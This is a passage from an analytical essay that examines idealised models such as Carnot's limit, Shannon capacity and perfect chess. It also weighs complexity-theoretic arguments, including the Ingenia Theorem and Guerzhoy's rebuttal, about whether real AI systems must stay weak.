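Accepting a rough plan hardly helps, because allowing an error of one per cent instead of one in a million only reduces the logarithm to a third. Setting prices instead of quantities doesn't help either, because nobody knows how to calculate shadow prices faster than the plan itself. Dividing the economy into separate problems would save much time, but every industry needs labour, which links them all. Shalizi argues that if the planners ignored such links, each computer would behave much like a firm, and the mismatches between them would resemble those of a market.

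But the estimate of a thousand years is for the methods and machines of 2012. Computers a thousand times faster would finish a plan within a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which gives a factor of a thousand in 17 years. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that an exponent of about 2.37 is enough in theory. With that exponent and the same starting point, one plan would take five months, though their method is not a practical program.

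More computing power would not supply the data. The planners need to know what every factory can make and from what inputs, and managers had good reasons to lie about it. Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for this. In one of the books discussed in *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a researcher complains that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent on the model. Somebody must also decide the relative value of millions of products, such as how many towels a sheet is worth. Many costs are not proportional to output. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs about the same half empty as full. Nobody has an efficient general method for problems that contain such costs.

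The Soviet Union ended in 1991, 52 years after Kantorovich's publication, without coming close to trying the idea. Political resistance blocked it long before the calculation could have failed, so the Soviet case is weaker evidence against the ideal than people sometimes suppose. Linear programming has become routine inside firms such as refineries and airlines, where the planner can inspect the equipment and the goal is profit.

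### Proving every theorem

First-order logic is a formal language that can express ordinary mathematics, given suitable axioms. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid statement in this language has a formal proof. A program that lists all possible proofs will therefore eventually find a proof of any theorem, and in the 1950s this encouraged people to write such programs.

The theorem does not specify how long "eventually" is. If ten different steps are possible at each point, a proof of 20 steps is one of $10^{20}$ candidates. A computer a thousand times faster can search for proofs only three steps longer in the same time. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion.

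In 1954 the logician Martin Davis programmed a procedure that can settle any statement about the addition of whole numbers. Its best result, as Davis (2001) recalls in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, was a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Mathematicians later showed that the procedure needs more than exponential time. A few years after 1954, Davis and Hilary Putnam noticed that a rival program failed on simple examples because it tested for contradictions inefficiently. They took this to be the main obstacle and found a much better test. The test worked very well, but their program still proved nothing very interesting because it kept generating irrelevant cases to test. Davis later called their optimism rather naive.

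Hao Wang had more success at about the same time. He wrote a program that proved all of the roughly 400 theorems of first-order logic in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Wang pointed out that this was possible only because all of those theorems can be put into one particularly simple form, so the result was less of a breakthrough than it looked.

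In 1965 Alan Robinson found a single rule, resolution, that is enough for all of first-order logic. From "A or B" and "not A, or C", it derives "B or C". To prove a theorem, the program adds the theorem's negation to the axioms and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. If the theorem follows from the axioms, the program is certain to reach one. But if it starts with 100 statements and a tenth of all pairs produce a new one, the first round adds about 500, the second about 17,000 and the third about 16 million. Davis reports that plain resolution could easily produce many thousands of statements without reaching a proof.

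Other researchers hoped to find a general method of solving problems that would need only knowledge of a subject added to it. The best-known attempt was the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote that faith in such schemes had led to published predictions of what computers would achieve and when. He added that the predictions might have come true if the inventors had been right about their schemes.

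He was reviewing *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field that the mathematician James Lighthill had written for Britain's Science Research Council. It was published with other scientists' comments in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill singled out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the disappointments of the previous 25 years. He argued that programs succeeded only when programmers had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge, as with DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments.

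McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general heuristics. This doesn't contradict Lighthill, since people can know about an obstacle and still underestimate it. Lighthill's survey led to a loss of confidence in British AI research that lasted almost a decade.

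Lighthill thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, and he was right. He refused to speculate about the twenty-first. In 1996 a program by William McCune, which built on the work that followed resolution, settled a conjecture that had been open for about 60 years. Genewein and colleagues mention that by 2026, 72 years after Davis's first program, AI systems could produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. Those systems learned from human mathematics and don't work through all proofs in order, so complete search was a poor guide to how they would work. It was an even poorer guide to when they would arrive.

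### Predicting everything

In an essay of 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all of it. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from this intellect, and he used the idea to introduce the theory of probability, which people need because they are ignorant of so much. Many people have nevertheless taken the passage to mean that enough data and calculation would let science predict anything.

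A model that assumes perfect knowledge of the present ignores measurement errors and how they grow. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout, which showed 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one at first, but the difference between them doubled about every four days, and by the second month the two runs had nothing in common.

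If an error starts at $e_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, it reaches a size $E$ after

$$t \;=\; d\,\log_2\frac{E}{e_0}$$

days. Lorenz's rounding changed the number by about one part in 4,000. Twelve doublings make such an error as large as the number itself, which takes 48 days and agrees with what he saw.

An important estimate from the 1960s was that errors in forecasts of the real atmosphere double every five days. If forecasters know today's temperatures to within 1 degree, and a forecast that is wrong by 8 degrees is worthless, then forecasts become worthless after three doublings, or 15 days. This is close to the well-known two-week limit on weather forecasts. People usually credit that limit to Lorenz's 1969 work, but *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) traces it to the five-day doubling time in another group's model. With this doubling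 time, measuring ten times as precisely would add only about 17 days, and a million times as precisely would add 100. Later models tended to give shorter doubling times. If errors double every two days, a tenfold improvement adds less than a week.

Even so, this calculation allows forecasts any distance ahead if the measurements are accurate enough. In 1969 Lorenz made the stronger claim that some fluids can't be predicted beyond a fixed time, however much the initial error is reduced. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that his 1963 equations can't show this because they don't describe how flows of different sizes affect one another.

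The argument is that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features half the size of a weather system to the whole system, and that each halving in size shortens the time by a factor of 0.63, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies then takes

$$5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + \cdots \;=\; \frac{5}{1-0.63} \;\approx\; 13.5 \text{ days}$$

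to ruin the forecast. Observing features a thousand times smaller than the weather system already gives all but about three hours of this.

The result depends on the factor of 0.63, which comes from the 5/3 spectrum, a particular distribution of energy among eddies. If the time were the same at every size, the sum would have no limit, and better measurements would always help. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it emphasises the 5/3 spectrum while using an equation for two-dimensional flow. Meteorologists still widely accept his conclusion that the range of prediction is finite.

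Lorenz published his equations 149 years after Laplace's essay, although Henri Poincaré had described the growth of small errors by 1908. Laplace's ideal did little direct harm to forecasting in the meantime. Meteorologists have since extended the range of useful forecasts by about a day per decade by improving their observations, models and computers together.

### Turing's machine

Turing designed his 1936 machine to settle a question in logic. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, and follows a fixed table of rules. Turing proved that a single universal machine can do the work of any other if someone writes the other machine's table on its tape. One piece of equipment could therefore carry out any calculation whose rules somebody can write down.

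Turing's 1936 model of computation ignored speed, memory limits, breakdowns and cost. In June 1948, engineers in Manchester ran the first program on an electronic computer that stored its instructions and data in the same memory, which held 1,024 bits. The program tried candidates one after another and took 52 minutes to find that the largest factor of 262,144, other than the number itself, is 131,072.

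Historians disagree about how much Turing's paper influenced the designers of early computers. John von Neumann, who wrote an influential design in 1945, knew the paper, and Turing designed a computer himself. But the engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly seem to have reached the idea of stored programs through practical work on an earlier machine. The theory may have been more useful for explaining what computers could do than for building them.

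The Turing machine's infinite tape is a harmless idealisation. A calculation that ends after $t$ steps can't reach any square more than $t$ squares from where it started, so a long enough finite tape gives the same answer. Few idealisations apply to real machines this well. This one does because the claim concerns only what a machine can calculate, given enough time and memory.

### Carnot's limit

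In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine can get out of heat. In its modern form, his answer is that the fraction of the heat an engine can turn into work is at most

$$\eta \;=\; 1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. A perfect engine can also run backwards and use work to move heat from the cold side to the hot side. If another engine got more work from the same heat, it could drive the perfect engine backwards and have work left over, and the pair would be a perpetual motion machine. Carnot thought of heat as an indestructible fluid, which was wrong, and William Thomson and Rudolf Clausius had to repair his argument around 1850.

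Carnot's formula limits the efficiency of an engine with steam at 150 °C and a condenser at 30 °C to 28 per cent. Engines in his day achieved a few per cent. Engineers learned from the formula that improvement was possible and that they should look for it in a wider range of temperatures. But the formula leaves out time, and a perfect engine would deliver no power because heat would take forever to flow between bodies of equal temperature.

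Rudolf Diesel's 1892 patent described an engine that closely followed Carnot's ideal cycle. He then worked out that it would need enormous pressures and would hardly produce enough work to overcome its own friction. He gave up on burning the fuel at a constant temperature but kept the high compression. In 1897, 73 years after Carnot's book, tests of Diesel's engine gave an efficiency of about 26 per cent, well above the steam engines of the time. Carnot's advice to start from a high temperature was sound, but copying his ideal cycle step by step would have failed.

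In 1975 the physicists F. L. Curzon and B. Ahlborn added time to the problem. They assumed that heat needs a temperature difference to flow and calculated the efficiency at which an engine delivers the most power as $1-\sqrt{T_c/T_h}$. For a coal-fired power station at West Thurrock in England, working between 25 °C and 565 °C, Carnot's formula gives 64 per cent and theirs gives 40. The station achieved 36. Their formula depends on assumptions about how heat flows and fits some other plants less well, but it forecasts much better than Carnot's because it includes the main constraint he ignored.

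### Channel capacity

In 1948 Shannon calculated how fast one can send information through a noisy channel. For a channel of bandwidth $B$, with signal power $S$ and noise power $N$, the limit in bits per second is

$$C \;=\; B\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times as strong as the noise can reliably carry at most about 30,000 bits per second. Below that limit, the sender can make errors as rare as desired by encoding long blocks of data together, but no code can achieve this above it.

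Shannon showed that codes chosen at random perform well on average, so at least one good code must exist, but he didn't say which code to use. A receiver with a random code has to compare the received signal with every possible message. For a block of 1,000 symbols carrying half a bit each, there are $2^{500}$ messages, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$. That exceeds Lloyd's estimate of the operations the universe could have performed, so decoding by this method is itself a computation that no machine could run.

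Engineers measured their distance from the limit in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels is a factor of 10 in power and 3 decibels is about a factor of 2. At half a bit per symbol, the signal energy per bit must be at least 0 decibels relative to the noise, or about 0.2 decibels if the sender uses only two kinds of signal. Without a code, keeping errors to one in 100,000 bits requires 9.6 decibels. By the 1980s, the codes on space probes needed about 2.5 decibels. Many specialists believed this was close to the practical limit, because the decoding methods they knew required too much computation beyond a point called the cutoff rate, which also corresponds to about 2.5 decibels in this case.

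In 1993, 45 years after Shannon's paper, Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima announced turbo codes, which needed a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.7 decibels per bit. That was within about 0.5 decibels of the limit for a sender that transmits only two different signals, so the sender used about 12 per cent more power than the theoretical minimum. Without a code, the sender would have needed almost nine times the minimum.

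A turbo code encodes the same data twice, the second time in a scrambled order. Two simple decoders then take turns estimating the probability of every bit, each starting from the other's estimates. The inventors repeated this up to 18 times. They had no proof that the code would come so close to the Shannon limit, but they could measure that it did. Researchers then returned to codes that Robert Gallager had invented in the early 1960s, which most engineers had neglected because the computers of the time could not make good use of them. By 2001 an improved version came within 0.04 decibels of the limit in simulations.

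### Perfect chess

Shannon's 1950 model of a perfect chess player leaves out only the time its search takes. Faster hardware was only part of the reason Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997.

Alpha-beta pruning shows how much computation an idea could save. Suppose White already has a move that guarantees a draw and is considering a second move. If Black has a winning reply to the second move, White can reject that move without looking at Black's other replies. If every position has 30 legal moves, looking eight moves ahead (four by each player) leads to about $6.6 \times 10^{11}$ final positions. Pruning reduces this to about 1.6 million if the best moves are always examined first.

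The saving depends on examining good moves first, so programmers needed a way to guess which moves were good. They had the program search a few moves deep, order the moves by the results, and then search deeper. They also had it store positions it had already examined, because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. When a capture was pending, they made it search further so it would not stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. Deep Blue combined such methods with special chips that examined about 200 million positions per second.

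Experts were poor at predicting progress in computer chess. In 1958 Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1973 Lighthill counted chess as a disappointment because the best programs only played like experienced amateurs. McCarthy reported that programs usually went wrong by overlooking a line of play and less often by misjudging a position, and he expected that master-level play would require programs to recognise patterns that correspond to "chess ideas". He also bet £250 that programs would improve enough by 1978, and lost. In 1983 a program reached master level mainly by searching deeper.

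Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though it was never close to Shannon's ideal of perfect play. A superintelligent machine might likewise surpass people by a wide margin while falling far short of AIXI, though nobody could work out that margin from theorems about AIXI.

### The seven cases together

| Ideal | What people hoped for | What it left out | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan for an economy | The best use of all resources | Computing time, honest data, agreed goals | Nobody tried it for a whole country; routine use in firms | 1939–1991, 52 years |
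| Complete proof search | A proof of any theorem | The number of possible proofs | Only simple theorems at first; other methods succeeded later | 1954–1973, 19 years to Lighthill's verdict |
| Laplace's intellect | Prediction of everything | Growth of small errors | Useful weather forecasts up to about two weeks | 1814–1963, 149 years |
| Turing's universal machine | One machine for every calculation | Speed, memory, breakdowns | Stored-program computers | 1936–1948, 12 years |
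| Carnot's engine | The most work from heat | Time, friction | Much better engines, still below the limit | 1824–1897, 73 years |
| Channel capacity | Almost no errors, up to a known rate | A code that receivers can decode | Turbo codes within about 0.5 decibels | 1948–1993, 45 years |
| Perfect chess | Play without error | Time to search | Deep Blue beat the champion but was far from perfect | 1950–1997, 47 years |

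The times depend heavily on which event counts as the end. The entry for complete proof search is short because it ends at Lighthill's verdict; it would be 72 years if it ended at the AI proofs of 2026. Carnot's entry would be shorter if it ended with one of the better steam engines built before Diesel's engine.

### Bound, target or forecast?

Carnot's formula sets a bound on every real engine, and Shannon's capacity sets one on every real code. Both were also useful targets, because engineers could measure how far their designs fell short. A team working on a code that reduced the gap from 2.5 decibels to 2.3 knew it had made progress and how much remained.

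Turing's proof and Shannon's chess search each helped by showing that a task was possible and giving programmers a structure to start from. Chess programs kept Shannon's tree of moves and replies, and most later ideas were ways to avoid searching parts of it.

None of the four models predicted what people would build or when. In 1948 the capacity formula was compatible with someone inventing turbo codes in 1960 and with nobody ever finding good codes. Forecasters had to rely on other evidence, and they erred in both directions. Newell and Simon's chess prediction was 29 years too early, while the specialists who trusted the cutoff rate were too pessimistic about codes.

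The three disappointments also began with correct mathematics. A linear problem with limited resources has a best plan, every valid statement of first-order logic has a proof, and in Laplace's physics the present determines the future. People went wrong when they treated the ideal as a procedure they could soon carry out on a large scale, or as evidence that something similar was achievable.

The same idealised model can guide or mislead practice, depending on what people want from it, so it is too simple to say that ideals work as bounds and fail as forecasts. Linear programming is a good target for running a refinery but was a bad one for running the Soviet Union. Complete proof search disappointed people who wanted a mechanical mathematician, but a later version of Davis and Putnam's test became the core of programs that engineers use to check chip designs.

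AIXI sets an upper bound on superintelligence but is a poor target. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a significant gap remains between the theory and today's AI practice. An engineer can calculate Carnot's limit from two temperatures and compare an engine's performance with it, but nobody can say even roughly how much of the gap to AIXI last year's progress in AI closed.

### Why seven cases give no base rate

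Four of the seven ideals count as successes here, but that proportion is almost useless as an estimate of the chance that AIXI will prove a good guide. Even if the seven were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 18 to 90 per cent.

These examples are not a random sample of idealised models. People remember Carnot and Turing because their ideas proved fruitful, and Soviet planning because it is part of a famous history. Suppose that scientists had proposed 100 idealised models, of which 10 proved useful, and that historians still discuss 8 of the useful ones and 5 of the other 90. A reader who counted only the remembered cases would find a success rate of 8 in 13, or 62 per cent, instead of the true 10 per cent. Other assumptions would produce an error in the opposite direction, and nobody has the full list of models needed to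 tell which assumptions are right.

The count also depends on when it is made, and some of today's failures may need more time. Someone who drew up the same table in 1973 would have followed Lighthill and listed chess as a disappointment. In 1990, channel capacity would have looked like a limit that engineers could approach only to within about 2 decibels.

The cases also overlap, so counting them separately makes the evidence look more extensive than it is. Shannon is responsible for two of the four successes, and chess and theorem proving are both difficult mainly because they require searching a huge number of possibilities. It is also unclear what should count as one case, since linear programming could be listed as a failure, a success, or one of each.

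A few examples can still refute a claim about all idealised models. The capacity theorem shows that engineers can learn from a procedure nobody could run, and resolution shows that a procedure guaranteed to succeed in theory need not soon become useful in practice.

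## Do proofs of intractability show that real machines must be weak?

Sceptics about superintelligence also reason from an idealised model. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, uses models in which machines have unlimited memory and inputs can be any size. Some writers conclude from it that the most important tasks get harder so quickly as they get larger that no machine could do much better than people. Like the argument from AIXI, this one needs a further step to get from the model to real machines.

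### Worst cases

An algorithm's worst-case complexity is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of a given size. Quicksort, a common way to sort a list, takes the first item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorts each part in the same way. A million names in random order require about 25 million comparisons on average. But if the names are already in order, each round removes only one name, and the sort takes about 500 billion comparisons. Programmers use quicksort anyway, because they can choose the dividing item at random, which makes a total anywhere near that high extremely unlikely.

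A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A method is "fast" if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input's size. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard. If P and NP differ, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast method, then no fast method can solve every case of the travelling salesman problem exactly. The reported refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't change this, because that hypothesis was a stronger claim than that P and NP differ.

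An NP-hardness proof leaves open how many cases are hard, how large a case must be before it is hard, and whether a nearly perfect answer would be good enough. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that people have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible.

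### Hard problems and runaway intelligence

The writer Ramez Naam used complexity to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors. He pointed out that computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet chemistry was still hard to simulate. He wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

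This figure follows if, for example, a mind of intelligence $I$ takes $I^2$ units of work to design and does $I$ units of work a month. A team with intelligence 1 then needs four months to build an AI with intelligence 2. In one month that AI does two units of work, enough to design a mind of intelligence $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which is 70 per cent of its own. But if the AI had four months, as the team did, it would do eight units of work and could design a mind of intelligence $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83.

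If every generation gets four months and starts from scratch, intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and levels off at 4. In a second post, Naam described a reader's spreadsheet in which almost every assumption of this kind led to levelling off. But designers don't usually start from scratch. If they keep all earlier work, the total work done, $I^2$, grows at the rate $I$ per month, so

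$$\frac{d(I^2)}{dt}=I \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dI}{dt}=\frac12$$

Intelligence then rises by half a unit a month for as long as the process continues. So Naam is right that this kind of difficulty would prevent an explosion in such a model, but it wouldn't keep machines near the human level.

Branwen adds that the AI could copy itself to make an equally intelligent machine, and that an intelligence explosion would matter even if it stopped somewhere above human level. The calculation also assumes fixed hardware, and Naam acknowledged that his graphs left out hardware improvements. The square is also a guess, since nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing a mind grows. Genewein and colleagues describe technological progress as a race between growing research capacity and growing difficulty. The difference between the two growth rates decides the outcome in the long run, but it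 is hard to measure early on.

### A chain of premises

Branwen reconstructs a more general argument behind such claims, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks unless they are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger tasks than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
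5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.
6. So powerful AI systems would change little, even all together.

The first two premises leave out the ways around a worst case. Software that solves logical formulas (the SAT problem, which is NP-hard) handled a satellite-scheduling problem with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. An agent can also accept an approximate answer, use a method that occasionally fails, or change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor.

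Branwen disputes the third premise, arguing that better code and more hardware could let one agent handle inputs several times as large as another's. This is true for some problems but not others, depending on how the running time grows with the input size $n$. With a million times as much computing power, an agent can handle inputs 1,000 times as large if the time grows as $n^2$, but can add only about 20 to $n$ if it grows as $2^n$.

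The fourth and fifth premises fail wherever agents compete, since a small advantage can decide who wins. Branwen compares the chess program Komodo, as rated in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If draws are ignored, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Diminishing returns can also still add up to large effects. A person has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and Branwen doubts that each extra neuron added as much as the one before, yet people have transformed the planet. AI systems could also have an effect by being numerous, because a trained program is easy to copy.

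The argument fails if any one of its premises is false, but its failure wouldn't show that machines will be powerful. Branwen thinks anyone who wants to derive limits on AI from computing resources must show how those resources affect performance on particular tasks, and how that performance affects economic or military results.

Branwen also criticises the technologist Nathan Myhrvold for arguing that people who work on computationally hard problems need never fear a lack of work. Myhrvold's examples of what machines could already do were chess and Go. Go is at least as hard as any problem in NP when the board can be any size, but a machine could beat the best human players without playing perfectly. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are more direct evidence against his reassurance to mathematicians.

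### The Ingenia Theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a stronger claim. They say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations paired with what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any method of machine learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program $A$, no longer than a set limit, for which

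$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

$\mathcal{D}_n$ is the distribution that supplies the examples, $s$ is a situation described in $n$ bits, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours people might show in $s$. If, in each situation, 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, choosing at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program must succeed slightly more often. The required margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than one divided by a fixed power of $n$. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

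They prove it intractable by connecting it to a more abstract problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of strings of $n$ bits, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some efficient program of at most $k$ bits predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that no fast method can do this, given standard assumptions about NP.

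Suppose now that somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the learner the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on new strings.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, conclude that none does.

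Hirahara's result rules this out, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look impressive but behaves differently from people in exponentially many situations. They add that modelling each mental ability separately doesn't avoid the problem, because combining the parts efficiently would be a fast way to build the whole.

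### Which data does the theorem cover?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof uses the letter $\mathcal{D}$ for two different things. In the story about Dr. Ingenia, it stands for the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a program can efficiently sample. Such distributions include strings labelled by a cipher. A learner could fail on those and still do well on human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure that a learner can use. For example, the rules of chess exclude most of the moves that a player might otherwise make.

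The proof therefore shows that no fast learner succeeds on every distribution of this kind, as computer scientists have long believed. Guerzhoy points out that replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would not change the mathematics. The same reasoning would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even apply to learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

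Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their idealised task gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one, because a real engineer has worse data and fewer methods than their imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia. That follows only if none of their changes made the task harder, but one did, by requiring the learner to cope with every distribution. The theorem applies to real machines, since it covers all possible learners, but nobody has shown that it applies to the task of learning from people.

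One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes every kind of pattern. Guerzhoy replies that their written working might make the patterns easier to learn, and that code for the same algorithms may already be in the training data. Some human behaviour is certainly unlearnable, such as a message encrypted with a random key that the learner never sees, but a sceptic would have to show that failing to predict such things matters. The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a bias well suited to images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour to be unlearnable.

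The theorem also doesn't specify the size at which situations become too complicated. Van Rooij and colleagues write that the necessary resources will be astronomical for situations of real-world complexity, but a proof of NP-hardness only describes how those resources grow as situations get larger.

Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the theorem as established and don't discuss the objection. They write that the Sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI, though they accept that AI systems may mimic people on narrowly defined tasks.

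*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) examines sceptical arguments about language models more generally. It finds that many of them amount to claims about what a model can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when they seem to be about what a computer can do at all. Others concern computing time. For example, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human thought requires solving the frame problem (roughly, working out which facts a change leaves unaffected). The frame problem is intractable in general, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly.

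The same paper presents a dilemma. Physical processes on Earth produced beings that use language, so if producing such beings is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ. But an easier response is to deny that worst-case hardness applies to the case that evolution had to solve. The dilemma also doesn't apply to the narrower claim about learning from records of human behaviour, since evolution had no such records.

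### The simplex method

Linear programming, which some Soviet economists hoped to use to plan the whole economy, shows that an algorithm's worst case may be a poor guide to how it performs in practice. The limits on resources define a region of possible plans with flat sides and corners, and one of the corners is always a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better.

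In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty designed problems that force it to visit every corner. A version with three quantities, none of which may be negative, is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & 100x_1+10x_2+x_3\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_1\le 1\\
& 20x_1+x_2\le 100\\
& 200x_1+20x_2+x_3\le 10{,}000
\end{aligned}$$

Dantzig's rule is to increase whichever quantity currently adds the most value per unit. Starting from zero, it passes through plans worth 100, 900, 1,000, 9,000, 9,100 and 9,900 before it reaches the best one, worth 10,000, so it visits all eight corners. Increasing $x_3$ first would have reached the best plan in one step. With $n$ quantities there are $2^n$ corners, so visiting every corner of a problem with 50 quantities would take about 36 years at a million steps a second.

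Engineers had used the simplex method for 25 years by then without running into anything like this. The method usually needs only a few times as many steps as there are limits. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation called smoothed analysis, which takes the worst possible problem and adds a small random error to its numbers. For one version of the simplex method, they proved that the average number of steps is then at most polynomial in the problem's size and in one divided by the size of the errors.

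Klee and Minty's example depends on numbers of very different sizes. With 50 quantities, the last limit is $10^{98}$, and errors in proportion to the largest numbers are far bigger than the small ones. Measurement errors in real data would therefore probably disrupt such a delicate arrangement. This explanation is incomplete, because many numbers in real problems are exactly zero. A steel factory uses no cotton, for example, but a random error would change that zero to a small amount.

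Klee and Minty's result was also about one method, and a proof that one algorithm is slow doesn't show that the problem it solves is hard. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different method solves every linear programming problem in a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

### Protein folding

Protein folding is itself a hard problem in theory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A chain of 100 amino acids has 99 links, and if each link could take just three positions, there would be $3^{99}$ possible shapes, or about $2\times10^{47}$. In a simplified model, the chain lies on a grid, each amino acid either repels or attracts water, and the best shape brings together as many of the water-repelling ones as possible. Researchers proved in 1998 that finding the best shape in this model is NP-hard.

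Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized supercomputers. In a 2020 blind test, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet published. Its typical error for a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom.

This doesn't contradict the proof. Cells need proteins that fold quickly and reliably, so evolution has mostly kept chains that do, and the hardest cases in the grid model may not resemble any natural protein. AlphaFold also relies on what it learned from about 170,000 known structures instead of searching for the lowest-energy shape. It compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives as well. If two distant parts of the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded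 protein.

AlphaFold's success doesn't show that every problem in biology has a similar shortcut. It learned from structures that experimenters had spent about half a century collecting, and few problems have comparable data. In 2021 it made confident predictions for 58 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins. Some of the rest are in stretches that have no fixed shape. It is also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. titotal, the physicist who disputed the claim about the falling apple, notes that researchers use AlphaFold more alongside experiments than in place of them. He adds that building a molecular factory would require predicting how proteins interact with everything around them, not just their shapes.

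### Knowing the laws and affording the calculation

titotal accepts that an AI with access to the internet could look up all the physics that matters in daily life. He argues that it might still be unable to work out the consequences. His example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, which affects the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell absorbs. In principle, one can calculate it from the Schrödinger equation. With $N$ electrons and a grid of $K$ points in each direction of space, an exact description needs about

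$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. For the 28 electrons in the basic unit of a salt crystal and 10 points in each direction, that is $10^{84}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Two more electrons would take it past Lloyd's limit on the universe's memory.

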